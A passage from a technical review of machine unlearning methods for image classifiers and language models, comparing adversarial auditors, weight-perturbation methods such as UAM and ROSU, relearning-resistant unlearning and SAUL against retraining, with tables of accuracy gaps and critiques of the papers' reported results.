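| Random relabelling | 99.88 | 98.10 | 92.17 | 52.97 | 2.19 |
| Method of Sharma and colleagues | 95.83 | 93.11 | 90.09 | 51.46 | 2.10 |
| SG-Unlearn | 99.48 | 93.51 | 89.40 | 51.34 | 1.43 |
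| SG-Unlearn, LiRA as auditor | 99.48 | 91.58 | 88.65 | 51.00 | 1.41 |
| SG-Unlearn with random relabelling | 99.68 | 94.68 | 92.37 | 52.30 | 1.17 |

SG-Unlearn's results on the forgotten images and its attack score are close to those of retraining, but it loses 3.5 points of test accuracy. Using LiRA, a stronger membership attack, as the auditor hardly changed the average gap from retraining here. On CIFAR-100, SG-Unlearn's average gap was 5.03, against 7.08 for random relabelling and 12.91 for fine-tuning. Most of that gap comes from lower accuracy on other images, with retain accuracy 10 points below the retrained model's and test accuracy 6.6 points below. Di and colleagues call the loss of test accuracy minimal, which is hard to accept for CIFAR-100.

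They also report a much smaller average gap in a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, 0.63 compared with 2.24 for random relabelling. That experiment used the same type of attack both as the auditor during unlearning and for the membership score afterwards, so the result doesn't show how well the model would resist a different attack.

The method continued to work well over several deletion requests. When Di and colleagues removed the 10% in five batches, the average gap was 1.56 after the first batch and 1.11 after the fifth. The newsgroup result, however, is not credible. SG-Unlearn's published accuracy is 100% on retained, forgotten and test posts, while the retrained model classified only 85.28% of the test posts correctly. Either the table contains an error or information about the test labels leaked into the training.

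The reported running times are also doubtful. According to the paper, SG-Unlearn took 1.47 minutes on CIFAR-10, or 0.88 with the faster solver, and retraining took 14.92. But the paper lists 30 passes for SG-Unlearn and 160 for retraining. At retraining's time per pass, 30 passes over the retain set alone should take about 2.8 minutes. The auditor's part is listed at 31.92 seconds per pass, which adds another 16 minutes, or 3.7 with the faster solver. If the times per pass are right, SG-Unlearn is slower than retraining unless it uses the faster solver, in which case it is a little over twice as fast as retraining.

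### Training the attacker and the model in turn

Sharma and colleagues avoid solving the auditor's problem at every step. Their attacker *A* is a small neural network of the transformer type. For each image it receives the model's class probabilities, the true label, and a measure of how much the output changes when the image gets some random noise. The model *D*, which they call the defender, and the attacker play

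min over *D*, max over *A*: *L*(*D*; *R*) + α · E[ln *A*(*f*) + ln(1 − *A*(*v*))],

where *A*(*f*) and *A*(*v*) are the probabilities of membership that the attacker gives to a forgotten and a validation image. If the attacker separates the two perfectly, the expectation is zero. If it can only guess, both probabilities are 0.5 and the expectation is 2 ln 0.5, or −1.39.

After 1,000 warm-up steps for the attacker, the two networks alternate gradient steps, with the attacker raising the objective and the defender lowering it. Each defender step treats the current attacker as fixed, whereas SG-Unlearn accounts for how the attacker will respond. Treating the attacker as fixed allows it to be any neural network. In tests by Di and colleagues, this method took 13.35 minutes on CIFAR-100, slightly longer than the 13.08 minutes for retraining.

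In their experiments on random forgetting, Sharma and colleagues report an average gap of 2.32 on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.37 for the best of the four older methods. On CIFAR-100 they report 5.48, but the four differences they published average 9.89. The same calculation gives 17.39 for fine-tuning, so their method is still well ahead of fine-tuning but far from matching retraining. The model classified 89.50% of the forgotten images correctly, compared with 75.25% after retraining, so it achieved less than half of the required drop.

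Class-wise forgetting worked better, with an average gap of 0.67 on CIFAR-10. For this task, Sharma and colleagues switched the attacker off after 30 steps because the class was easy to forget and general accuracy was harder to keep. The rest of the training was essentially fine-tuning on the retain set. Fine-tuning alone left the model classifying 91.64% of the forgotten class correctly, so the short adversarial start mattered. A few steps of gradient ascent might have had the same effect.

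Sharma and colleagues noticed that the defender tends to fool the attacker mainly by changing its last layer, while the internal features of forgotten and validation images remain different. They added a term that pairs forgotten images with validation images and makes their features correlate. It's not obvious why this should help, since the paired images are unrelated. It reduced the average gap by only about a quarter of a point.

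### An auditor inside the network

*Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents SURE, a method that deals directly with the model's internal features, the numbers it computes just before its final classification layer. The auditor is a small two-layer network that receives these features, but not the model's answers, and predicts whether the image comes from the forget set or from a validation set.

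Let *L*_A be the auditor's loss, which is high when it guesses badly. The auditor's weights minimise *L*_A, while the layers that compute the features minimise

*L*(θ; *R*) − λ*L*_A.

SURE trains the model and the auditor at once by placing a gradient reversal layer between the model's features and the auditor. The layer passes the features on unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back. The same update makes the auditor better at telling the two sets apart and the features less useful for doing so. The technique comes from a 2016 method for adapting a model to a new source of data.

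Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tested SURE with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. When they removed images from a single class, accuracy differed from the retrained model's by 0.46 points on retained images, 1.00 on forgotten images, 0.34 on test images and 0.84 on test images of the affected class. These gaps average 0.66 points, compared with 1.42 for ℓ₁-sparse and 1.61 for SCRUB. These figures come from the best pass of each run. Averaged over the best five passes, the gap rises to 1.50 for SURE, 2.29 for ℓ₁-sparse and 2.12 for SCRUB, so SURE is still the closest of the three to retraining, but much of that closeness depends on picking the right pass. SURE also performed better than the other two methods when the forget set was reduced from the 500 images used for tuning to 100 or 10.

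In the more interesting test, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the model's weights and labels each image according to its nearest neighbours in feature space. Of the methods tested, SURE brought the attack's accuracy closest to its accuracy on the retrained model. The forget set had only ten images, so the numbers are noisy, but attacking the features is sound in principle. A model computes its answers from its features, so the answers can't reveal more about the forget set than the features do, and they may reveal less.

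For a random forget set of 1,000 images, attacks on the model's outputs barely distinguished any method from retraining, and SURE needed more updates than other methods. SURE's advantage was clearest when the forget set came from one class.

### Held-out data without an adversary

All three adversarial methods need examples that the model never trained on, and Mirlach and colleagues use such examples without any auditor. Their method, ReGUn, repeats four steps:

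1. Take a batch of forgotten images and count how many belong to each class.
2. Draw held-out images with the same number from each class.
3. Run the original model on the held-out images and average its predictions into a single distribution *q*.
4. Update the model so that its prediction for every forgotten image in the batch moves towards *q*, while training on retained images as usual.

The loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary retain loss and the KL divergence between *q* and the predictions on the forgotten images. Compared with ordinary training on both sets, the only notable extra computation is one run of the original model on the held-out batch.

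Mirlach and colleagues present *q* as the behaviour of a model on unseen data. This is true for the batch as a whole, but not for any one image. A random batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images contains about 13 from each class, so *q* gives each class a probability of roughly 10%. A retrained model would usually be confident that a forgotten frog is a frog, while ReGUn's target gives "frog" and "ship" about the same probability. The model never reaches that target because training on the retained frogs pushes its predictions back towards "frog". As with AMUN, the result depends on when the two effects balance and on how long training lasts.

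Their own experiments support this reading. The average gap for 10% forgetting was 2.02 when *q* came from a retrained model and 1.99 when it came from the original, even though the retrained model should give a better target. The two models disagreed on single held-out images, but averaging over a batch removed at least 88% of the disagreement in every experiment with random forgetting. The choice of model matters in class-wise forgetting, because the original model's *q* for a batch containing only automobiles strongly favours "automobile", which is the opposite of what unlearning should do.

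ReGUn works well despite its crude target. For 10% forgetting on CIFAR-10, its average gap was 2.00, second to AMUN's 1.46. With Swin-T on Tiny-ImageNet, ReGUn had the smallest average gap, 3.05, and AMUN was next at 5.93, but ReGUn's test accuracy was still 6.6 points below the retrained model's.

Mirlach and colleagues don't compare ReGUn with any of the adversarial methods, so it's unclear how much an adversary improves on using held-out data alone. Di and colleagues do show some benefit from their auditor. With α set to zero, SG-Unlearn becomes fine-tuning on the retain set. Over ten runs, setting α to 1 instead made the losses on forgotten and test images more alike, especially on CIFAR-100. Adding the auditor to random relabelling also reduced the average gap from 2.19 to 1.17 on CIFAR-10, but a fixed target built from the same test images might have achieved as much in both cases.

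Comparing gaps across the papers doesn't show whether the auditor works better than *q*, because even fine-tuning, the simplest baseline, gives different results. Di and colleagues' fine-tuned model still classified 98.51% of the forgotten images correctly, but Mirlach and colleagues' classified only 93.39%, slightly less than a retrained model. A fair experiment would keep the model, the held-out images and the computation the same and replace only the auditor with *q*. There is some reason to expect the auditor to do better, since it can find differences that nobody thought to specify, while *q* captures only an average.

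### Passing the audit without forgetting

For a random forget set, a model that fails the audit has not unlearned completely, because a retrained model would pass. But passing doesn't prove that unlearning is complete, because it shows only that one type of classifier, given certain outputs, found no difference.

Di and colleagues tested SG-Unlearn on a vision transformer with CIFAR-10. After unlearning, the attack used in training was right 50.19% of the time, practically the same as guessing. Yet the model classified 83.22% of the forgotten images correctly and only 74.76% of the test images, while the retrained model scored 74.83% and 74.27%. An attacker could simply call an image a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. With equally many forgotten and test images, this rule would be right about 54% of the time, more often than the attack used in training.

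One possible explanation is that the model can make the losses match in two ways. It can raise the loss on the forgotten images, or it can lower the loss on the auditor's test images by learning them. Di and colleagues measure test accuracy on other test images, where such learning wouldn't show, but they estimate the attack's success on the auditing set. It would be safer to let the gradient pass only through the outputs for forgotten images, and to run the final audit with fresh test images.

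SURE has a different weakness because its auditor doesn't receive the labels. Suppose a model correctly classifies all the forgotten images and 94% of the unseen ones, is as confident when it's wrong as when it's right, and spreads its mistakes evenly across the classes. The two sets of features could then look the same as groups, but anyone with the labels could see the difference in accuracy.

A stronger attack, such as RMIA, would also judge each image separately. An auditor that compares two groups can miss differences on single images if they cancel out. Sharma and colleagues tested four attacks that they hadn't used in training, and their method stayed closer to retraining than older methods did. But those attacks use correctness, confidence and entropy (a measure of uncertainty), which can all be calculated from the probabilities and labels that the training attacker already received.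 None of the three adversarial papers reports how a finished model does against RMIA. Di and colleagues use LiRA as an auditor, but don't report how well LiRA does against a model trained to fool the support-vector machine. An attacker could also compare the forgotten images with retained ones, which none of these auditors does.

### When forgotten and unseen examples should differ

The audit also assumes that the forgotten and unseen examples come from the same distribution, which isn't true in class-wise forgetting. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Di and colleagues, the attack identified forgotten images with 99.35% accuracy on the retrained model, because that model fails on the missing class and does well on the test images. A model that reduced the attack to guessing would therefore behave very differently from a retrained one. The attack was still 98.14% accurate on SG-Unlearn, but SG-Unlearn's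 average gap was 1.72, compared with 0.03 for plain random relabelling.

Smaller mismatches can occur even when the forget set is random. These are the attack's AUC scores in two other experiments by Di and colleagues:

| | Retrained | Random relabelling | SG-Unlearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 54.22 | 54.11 | 50.89 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.77 | 57.02 | 53.41 |

SG-Unlearn came closest to 50% on both SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, which left it further from retraining than random relabelling was. On SVHN this also gave it a larger average gap, 1.67 against 0.71 for random relabelling. On Tiny-ImageNet its average gap was still smaller, at 2.39 against 3.91.

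The cause on Tiny-ImageNet seems to be the experimental set-up. The retrained model correctly classified 50.57% of the forgotten images and 59.67% of the test images, a difference far too large to be chance in a forget set of thousands of images. Mirlach and colleagues found almost no difference on the same dataset with another model (59.54% and 59.27%). Perhaps Di and colleagues processed the training and test images differently. An auditor can detect such a difference, and the unlearner then changes the model to hide it, even though it is unrelated to the forget set's influence.

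One remedy is to compare the forgotten examples with unseen ones of the same kind. SURE does this when it forgets part of a class, by drawing its validation set from the same distribution as the forget set. For a whole class, this comparison creates the opposite problem, because the original model already recognises both the automobiles in the forget set and unseen ones. The auditor may therefore find little difference between the two even before unlearning begins. The model then has to lose the class through training on the other classes.

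Suitable unseen examples may also be hard to get when one person requests deletion. Di and colleagues tested a similar case with celebrity photographs, where the model detects smiles and the forget set consists of certain people's pictures. The attack's AUC on the retrained model was 51.03%, so pictures of other people were a good enough comparison. Pictures of other people probably wouldn't work for a model that recognises the people themselves, because the auditor would need new photographs of someone who has just asked the company to delete the ones it has.

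## How does perturbing the model's weights help it forget?

An auditor gives unlearning a stopping point, but it needs examples the model never trained on. Another family of methods perturbs the weights adversarially and needs only the forget set and the retain set. At each step, the method finds a small shift of the weights that makes the model worse on the forget set. It then lowers the retain loss measured at the shifted weights.

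*Unlearning-Aware Minimization* (2025) introduced this approach for unlearning, under the name UAM. Let *u* be the shift and *r* the greatest length it may have. Cai and colleagues write the core of the method as

minimise over θ: *L*(θ + *u*; *R*), where *u* maximises *L*(θ + *u*; *F*) subject to ‖*u*‖ ≤ *r*.

The forget loss has gradient *g*_F at θ, and the retain loss has gradient *g*_R. Since *r* is small, the forget loss is almost linear within that distance and rises fastest along its gradient, so the best shift is *u* = *r* · *g*_F/‖*g*_F‖. The method computes the retain gradient at θ + *u* and uses it to update θ.

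UAM takes its structure from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a 2021 training method. SAM shifts the weights towards higher loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This leads to weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. SAM uses the same loss for both steps, while UAM uses the forget loss for the shift and the retain loss for the update.

This formula doesn't obviously make a model forget. Suppose a model has a single weight, the retain loss is lowest at 10, the forget loss is lowest at 4, and *r* is 0.5. The inner step pushes the weight away from 4 by 0.5, so a weight of 9.5 moves to 10. Minimizing the retain loss after this push therefore leaves the weight at 9.5. Fine-tuning on the retain set would leave it at 10, slightly farther from the weight that suits the forgotten data. In this example the formula protects retention, and the forgetting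 has to come from somewhere else. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, UAM reduced accuracy on a forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 0.02%, so its full update must do more than this formula, which covers only the choice of the shifted point.

### Coupling

The inner step can also damage the retained data. To a first approximation, a shift *u* changes the retain loss by *g*_R · *u*. For UAM's shift, this is

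*r* · ‖*g*_R‖ · cos ψ, with cos ψ = (*g*_F · *g*_R) / (‖*g*_F‖ ‖*g*_R‖),

where ψ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is the coupling. If it is positive, the step that raises the forget loss also raises the retain loss, and the outer step has to begin by repairing that damage. At zero coupling there is no such cost, and with negative coupling the inner step even helps the retained data.

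Cai and colleagues found positive coupling in every setting they measured. The coupling was low in class-wise forgetting and high in random forgetting, where the forgotten and retained images have the same mix of classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks.

The coupling is probably positive because these models were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. At a minimum of the training loss, the two gradients point in opposite directions, which is the cancellation that motivates descent-ascent. With weight decay, training ends where the loss gradient balances the penalty's gradient, not where the loss gradient is zero, so the two gradients have a component in common.

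### Removing the shared part

ROSU, short for retain-orthogonal surrogate unlearning, allows only shifts at right angles to the retain gradient. The best of these comes from subtracting from the forget gradient its part along the retain gradient:

*q* = *g*_F − [(*g*_F · *g*_R)/‖*g*_R‖²] *g*_R, and *u* = *r* · *q*/‖*q*‖.

If *u* is at right angles to *g*_R, the part of *g*_F that ROSU subtracts contributes nothing to *g*_F · *u*, so *g*_F · *u* = *q* · *u*. This is at most *r*‖*q*‖, with equality only if *u* has length *r* and points along *q*.

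In an example with two weights, *g*_R = (2, 0), *g*_F = (3, 4) and *r* = 0.1. The gradients have lengths 2 and 5 and their dot product is 6, so the coupling is 6/(2 × 5) = 0.6. Subtracting from *g*_F its component along *g*_R, which is (3, 0), leaves *q* = (0, 4).

| | Shift | Rise in forget loss | Rise in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAM's inner step | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| ROSU's inner step | (0, 0.10) | 0.40 | 0 |

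ROSU gives up a fifth of the forgetting and avoids any first-order harm to performance on the retained data. The ratio of the two gains, 0.8, is the sine of the angle ψ. This is true in general, because the shared part of *g*_F has length ‖*g*_F‖ · |cos ψ|, so by Pythagoras' theorem the rest has length ‖*g*_F‖ · sin ψ. The restriction gives up the most forgetting when the coupling is strong, which is also when it is most needed. ROSU keeps 99.5% of the gain with a coupling of 0.1, 44% with 0.9, and 14% with 0.99.

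"Retain-neutral", the paper's term for such a shift, holds only to first order, since the retain loss can still change through its curvature. If *M* is an upper limit on that curvature, the change is at most *Mr*²/2, and the retain loss at UAM's shifted point exceeds the loss at ROSU's by at least

*r*‖*g*_R‖ cos ψ − *Mr*².

In the example, the guaranteed advantage is 0.02 when *M* = 10, but the bound falls to −0.08 when *M* = 20, so it no longer guarantees any advantage. A network that has nearly fitted its retained data has a small *g*_R, so the theorem guarantees ROSU an advantage only if the shift is very short.

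A full ROSU step goes as follows:

1. Compute *g*_F on a batch of forgotten examples and *g*_R on a batch of retained ones.
2. Compute *q*. If it is almost zero, take an ordinary step on the retained batch and stop here.
3. Shift the weights by *u* and compute the retain gradient *h* at the shifted point.
4. Form *v* = *h* + (*r*/‖*q*‖)*h*′, where *h*′ is the part of *h* at right angles to both *g*_R and *q*.
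5. Update θ ← θ + *s* · *q*/‖*q*‖ − η*v*, where *s* is the length of the forgetting step.

Step 5 does the forgetting explicitly, along the same direction as the shift. Step 4 has an extra term because changing θ also changes *u*. The exact correction involves the second derivatives of the forget loss, which Cai and colleagues replace with the identity matrix. They also ignore the change in the direction of *g*_R. They prove that the error is small if the true second derivatives are close to the identity, but there's no particular reason to expect that of a deep network.

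Other methods discourage the conflict without forbidding it. *OFMU* (2025) raises the forget loss in an inner loop, with a penalty on the similarity of the two gradients, then restores performance on the retain set in an outer loop. *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining* (2025) takes a temporary step that lowers the retain loss and evaluates the forgetting objective after it. To first order, this favors weights at which the two gradients align. Alignment helps here because the method lowers its forgetting objective as well as the retain loss, so one update can do both.

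### How close ROSU comes to retraining

Cai and colleagues tested ROSU with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and with VGG, an older image network, on Tiny-ImageNet. The table shows the summed accuracy gap to retraining, in percentage points. "Negative gradient" is their name for plain gradient ascent. PCGrad and OrthoGrad also remove retain directions from the forget gradient, but only in the final update, and they use no shifted point.

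| | Random, CIFAR-10 | Random, CIFAR-100 | Random, Tiny-ImageNet | Class-wise, CIFAR-10 | Class-wise, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative gradient | 100.26 | 164.31 | 219.17 | 24.95 | 95.49 |
| Fine-tuning | 5.75 | 23.98 | 40.42 | 29.18 | 84.98 |
| ℓ₁-sparse | 5.34 | 5.44 | 4.27 | 5.89 | 2.88 |
| PCGrad | 4.08 | 11.80 | 26.57 | 3.70 | 5.47 |
| OrthoGrad | 2.05 | 8.93 | 14.67 | 4.70 | 10.46 |
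| UAM | 2.43 | 2.54 | 16.35 | 0.83 | 1.36 |
| ROSU | 0.26 | 0.67 | 3.74 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

ROSU has the smallest gap in every column, and also in class-wise forgetting on Tiny-ImageNet, where its gap is 0.01. In random forgetting on CIFAR-10, it correctly classified 95.13% of the forgotten images and 94.29% of the test images, compared with 95.11% and 94.38% for the retrained models. Those differences are smaller than the variation between retrained models. The run took 2.92 minutes, compared with 2.44 for UAM and 33.8 for retraining.

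The 100.26 for negative gradient averages very different outcomes. Mean retain accuracy was 64.30% with a standard deviation of 45.24 points over three runs, so two models probably kept most of their accuracy while the third lost nearly all of it.

The baselines are not all directly comparable because Cai and colleagues took some of the results from the UAM paper instead of rerunning the methods. Reporting only the best configuration for each task also partly explains a difference of 0.02 points in forget accuracy.

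The ROSU paper attributes the method's advantage to coupling and points out that the gap shrinks most, compared with UAM, in random forgetting. This is true in percentage points, but UAM also had larger gaps to reduce there. In random forgetting, UAM's gap is about 9 times ROSU's on CIFAR-10 and 4 times ROSU's on the other two datasets. In class-wise forgetting, the ratios are 5, 10 and 127, though the last means little because it divides by a gap of 0.01. Low coupling should make the two methods nearly identical, so something other than coupling must contribute to the improvement.

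### Which parts of the update matter

Removing one component at a time gives these summed accuracy gaps for random forgetting:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ROSU | 0.26 | 0.67 | 3.74 |
| Without the correction in step 4 | 1.03 | 12.86 | 8.16 |
| Retain step only | 4.93 | 8.75 | 31.69 |
| Forgetting step only | 285.64 | 251.97 | 219.45 |

With only the retain step, the CIFAR-10 model still classified 99.66% of the forgotten images correctly. This agrees with the single-weight example, where the min-max objective alone causes no forgetting. With only the forgetting step, accuracy on retained images fell to 1.41%, far below the 10% expected from random guessing. Each forgetting step left the retain loss unchanged to first order, so the damage must come from curvature and from errors in the estimated retain gradient, which add up over many steps.

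The correction matters a lot in random forgetting but hardly at all in class-wise forgetting, where leaving it out gave a gap of 0.15 on CIFAR-10, against 0.17 for the full method. Its mathematical justification is weak, because the crude substitute works better than the true second derivatives it replaces. When Cai and colleagues used the true derivatives, training collapsed early in the two random-forgetting settings with the highest coupling. In practice, the substitute lengthens the retain step by a factor of 1 + *r*/‖*q*‖ in every direction except those of *g*_R and *q*. High coupling makes *q* short and the factor large, so the retained data get more protection when the conflict is worst.

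A test of the shift length *r* makes the effect of removing the correction harder to interpret. Values of *r* from 0.001 to 0.01 gave gaps between 0.67 and 0.73 on CIFAR-100, and values from 0.001 to 0.005 gave gaps between 0.24 and 0.27 on CIFAR-10. The correction is proportional to *r* for a given *q*, so if removing it raises the gap from 0.67 to 12.86, changing *r* tenfold should have some effect. One difference is that the runs testing *r* switched the forgetting step off after the early passes and chose a separate checkpoint for each value.

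It's therefore unclear how much the shifted point contributes. With *r* = 0, ROSU's update would be the same as PCGrad's except for the length of the forgetting step, which shrinks with *q* in PCGrad but stays at a length the researchers choose in ROSU. A run with *r* = 0 and everything else unchanged would show whether the min-max structure is needed to close the gap or a well-controlled step length is enough.

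### The size of the retained batch

ROSU shifts the weights at right angles to the gradient of one batch of retained images, normally 128, rather than that of the whole retain set. To measure the resulting error, Cai and colleagues held the original model fixed and drew 500 pairs of forget and retain batches for each of seven retain-batch sizes, from 128 to 8,192. They recorded the absolute cosine between ROSU's direction and the full retain gradient, which would be zero if the two were exactly at right angles. The cosine moved towards zero as the retain batches grew, most visibly in random forgetting on CIFAR-100.

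In training runs with retain batches of 64 to 512 images, class-wise forgetting succeeded at every size, though the smallest batches caused temporary drops in retain accuracy. Random forgetting was more sensitive to batch size. Small batches often lowered forget accuracy too far and weakened retention, while larger ones made training smoother. This fits the coupling explanation, because an error in the estimated retain gradient does more harm when a large part of the forget gradient lies along the retain gradient.

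ROSU can also protect several directions at once. On CIFAR-100, shifting the weights at right angles to the gradients of two, four and eight individual retained images gave gaps of 0.31, 0.48 and 0.18, compared with 0.67 for the usual version. Protecting more directions didn't steadily shrink the gap, and with three runs, differences this small are hard to separate from chance.

### What the accuracy gap hides

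ROSU's membership score on CIFAR-10 is 7.88%, compared with 11.61% for the retrained models. This means the attack classifies nearly 190 more of the 5,000 forgotten images as training data after ROSU than after retraining. ROSU's model and the retrained models label the same share of the forgotten images correctly, so ROSU's model is probably too confident about many of them.

Several methods with larger accuracy gaps than ROSU come closer to the retrained model's membership score. PCGrad scores 8.85%, ℓ₁-sparse 8.20% and UAM 8.02%. On CIFAR-100, ℓ₁-sparse is 3.28 points from the retrained model's score and ROSU is 6.02 points away, although ROSU's accuracy gap is one-eighth as large. Protecting eight directions produced the smallest accuracy gap but hardly changed the membership score.

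The membership score alone isn't enough to rank the methods, because a model that has lost its accuracy can still match the retrained model's score. On Tiny-ImageNet, negative gradient comes closest to the retrained model's score, within 2.05 points, but classifies only 0.6% of the test images correctly.

### Making forgotten material harder to relearn

Researchers also perturb the weights to make forgetting harder to undo. Brief further training on a few forgotten examples can bring back much of what a language model had apparently unlearned. *Beyond Sharp Minima* (2025) attributes this to unlearning leaving the weights in a sharp minimum, where the loss changes so steeply with the weights that a small update is enough to undo the forgetting.

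Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, simulate that update during unlearning. (Fan also led the work on SalUn.) Let *G*(θ) be a forgetting objective that is low when the model has forgotten. They solve

minimise over θ: [maximum over ‖*u*‖ ≤ *r* of *G*(θ + *u*)] + λ*L*(θ; *R*).

UAM shifts the weights to make the model forget and then tests retention, whereas the adversary here shifts them to bring the knowledge back. *G* must therefore stay low throughout the neighbourhood of the weights.

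The shift that raises *G* most is again *r* times the normalised gradient. Substituting it gives, to first order, *G*(θ) + *r*‖∇*G*(θ)‖, so the method penalises steepness. Suppose two models both have *G* = 1, with gradients of length 50 and 5. With *r* = 0.01, the worst nearby values are 1.5 and 1.05, so the second model scores better.

In the main experiment, *G* was negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the forgotten texts as answers the model should avoid. The model was Zephyr-7B, tested on four-choice questions about hazardous biology from the WMDP benchmark, where guessing scores 25%. Before unlearning, it answered 63.7% of these questions correctly, and 58.1% of the general-knowledge questions in the MMLU benchmark. After unlearning, Fan and colleagues trained the models on a few forgotten examples. The columns give accuracy in per cent.

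| | No relearning | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, three passes | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26 | 43 | 61 | 63 | 63 | 44 |
| NPO with SAM | 26 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 41 | 42 |
| NPO with random shifts | 26 | 35 | 50 | 59 | 58 | 41 |
| NPO with averaged weights | 26 | 31 | 55 | 60 | 57 | 46 |

With SAM, 20 examples restored only a tenth of the lost accuracy, compared with almost half for plain NPO. But 60 examples restored about three quarters of it, so SAM slows relearning but doesn't prevent it. This is expected, because the objective protects only a small neighbourhood around the model's weights, and longer training moves the weights outside it. A model retrained without the material would also learn something from 60 examples, so complete resistance isn't the right target.

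Random shifts did as well as SAM against further training on 40 examples, so part of the protection comes from smoothness in general rather than from a worst-case search. SAM was clearly better against repeated passes over the same 20 examples. It also helped when the further training used unrelated data, such as news articles or school mathematics problems. The results were sensitive to *r*. Fan and colleagues used 0.01, found little benefit at 0.001, and found that 0.1 interfered with forgetting.

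The model loses a lot of general knowledge, mostly because of NPO. Its score fell from 58% to 44% with NPO alone and to 42% with NPO and SAM. RMU, a method that scrambles internal features in three of the model's layers, kept the score at 57%, but its unlearning was easier to reverse than with NPO and SAM.

*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* recommends almost the reverse. Its method, Sharp MinMax, divides the model into two parts, training one with SAM on the retained data and making the other sharp on the forget set, to keep the two sets from interfering with each other. The method did best on forget sets that the model had strongly memorised. It isn't a defence against relearning, and it could make relearning easier if sharpness does have that effect.

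### Forgetting up to a threshold

Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, combine the same idea with a rule for when to stop. They treat forgetting as a constraint:

minimise *L*(θ; *R*) subject to *L*(θ; *F*) ≥ α.

A multiplier λ controls how strongly each update pushes the forget loss up. After every batch it becomes

λ ← max(0, λ + μ[α − *L*(θ; *F*)]),

so it grows while the forget loss is below α and shrinks once the loss is above. When λ reaches zero, the method trains only on the retained data. This takes time. With α = 10 and μ = 0.001, a hundred steps at a forget loss of 2 raise λ by 0.8, and at a loss of 12 it takes 400 steps to bring it back down. The push therefore continues for a while after the model has met the constraint.

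SAUL replaces both losses with their worst cases over nearby weights. For the retain set, it uses the highest loss within a small distance of the current weights. For the forget set, it uses the lowest, where the forgotten material is easiest to recover, and requires even that loss to exceed α. SAUL also keeps separate running averages of past gradients for the two sets, so that neither distorts the other's step sizes.

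Choi and colleagues made Llama-3.2-1B forget 1% of the authors in TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They tuned most methods until the model's answers about those authors shared almost no words with the correct ones, then measured how much other knowledge the model kept, on a scale where the original model scores 81.9. SAUL scored 72.8, and the method of Fan and colleagues scored 55.2. SAUL's score fell to 57.3 without the threshold, 66.0 without the forget-side shift, and 61.2 without either. The threshold contributes most, and the shift helps only in combination with it. Adding the threshold to the method of Fan and colleagues raised its score to 57.6.

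These results don't establish that the model resists relearning. Choi and colleagues state that stability under small weight changes doesn't by itself imply resistance to recovery attacks, and their main experiments measure forgetting and retained knowledge.

SAUL's stated aim is to forget enough, "but no more than necessary", yet its threshold, α, has no connection to retraining. If the loss is the usual average per token (a word or part of a word), α = 10 means the model gives the correct token a typical probability of about 0.005%. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary would give a loss of 11.8, so the constraint makes the model nearly as bad as random guessing on the forgotten answers.

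An experiment that includes a retrained model as a reference shows the difference. The task, MUSE Books, is to forget the text of the Harry Potter novels. Higher scores mean the model reproduces more of that text.

| | Exact text of the novels | Facts from the novels | Facts to be kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| SAUL | 0.0 | 0.8 | 48.3 |

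The retrained model still contains a fair amount of information about Harry Potter, presumably from other texts. SAUL removes nearly all of it, but scores 26 points lower than the retrained model on the facts it should have kept. On a membership measure, the retrained model scores 0, the original model −57.5, SAUL −16.7, and Fan and colleagues' method −2.1, although their method retains even fewer of the facts to be kept than SAUL does. A lower α might bring SAUL closer to retraining, but choosing it would require estimating the retrained model's loss on the forgotten text.

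## Which retained data should an unlearning update use?

Most unlearning methods protect retained knowledge by training on small batches of retained data, usually chosen at random. A batch might contain 128 of 45,000 retained images, and an update can damage the images outside it. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) estimate this effect from gradients in *How Hard Can It Be?*. When a model takes a step of size η to lower its loss on an example with gradient *g*, its loss on another example with gradient *h* changes by about −η(*g*·*h*). Losses on examples with similar gradients therefore rise and fall together.

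Suppose a model with three weights should forget a picture of an aquarium fish, whose gradient is (1, 0, 0). A retained trout has the gradient (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a retained truck has (0, 0, 1). Each update takes a step of size 0.1 that raises the loss on the aquarium fish and an equal step that lowers the loss on one retained picture. These are the approximate changes in loss:

| Retained picture in the batch | Aquarium fish | Trout | Truck |
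|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | +0.10 | +0.08 | −0.10 |
| Trout | +0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

With the truck in the batch, the model forgets the aquarium fish but gets almost as much worse at recognizing trout. Replacing the truck with the trout prevents that decline but also removes four fifths of the forgetting.

Some methods select a subset of the retained data once, before unlearning starts. Others control which retained examples go into each batch, or generate new examples that the model is especially likely to get wrong.

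### Protecting the nearest neighbours

*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the retain set into "adjacent" examples, which are closely related to the forget set, and "remote" ones. In the main experiment, a ResNet-18 sorts CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad groups of five classes each. The forget set is the aquarium fish class, the adjacent examples are the other four classes in the fish group, and the remote examples are the other 95 classes.

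Dividing the retained data this way reveals damage that average accuracy doesn't show. For example, after unlearning with the class-forgetting method DELETE, the model had 98.37% accuracy on the remote training images but only 3.57% on the other fish. Its accuracy over the whole retain set was still about 94.5%.

Labels don't always show which examples are related, so Cheng and colleagues also tested a rule that finds the adjacent examples automatically:

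1. Run every training image through the original model and record its internal features.
2. For each forgotten image, find the 20 retained images with the most similar features.
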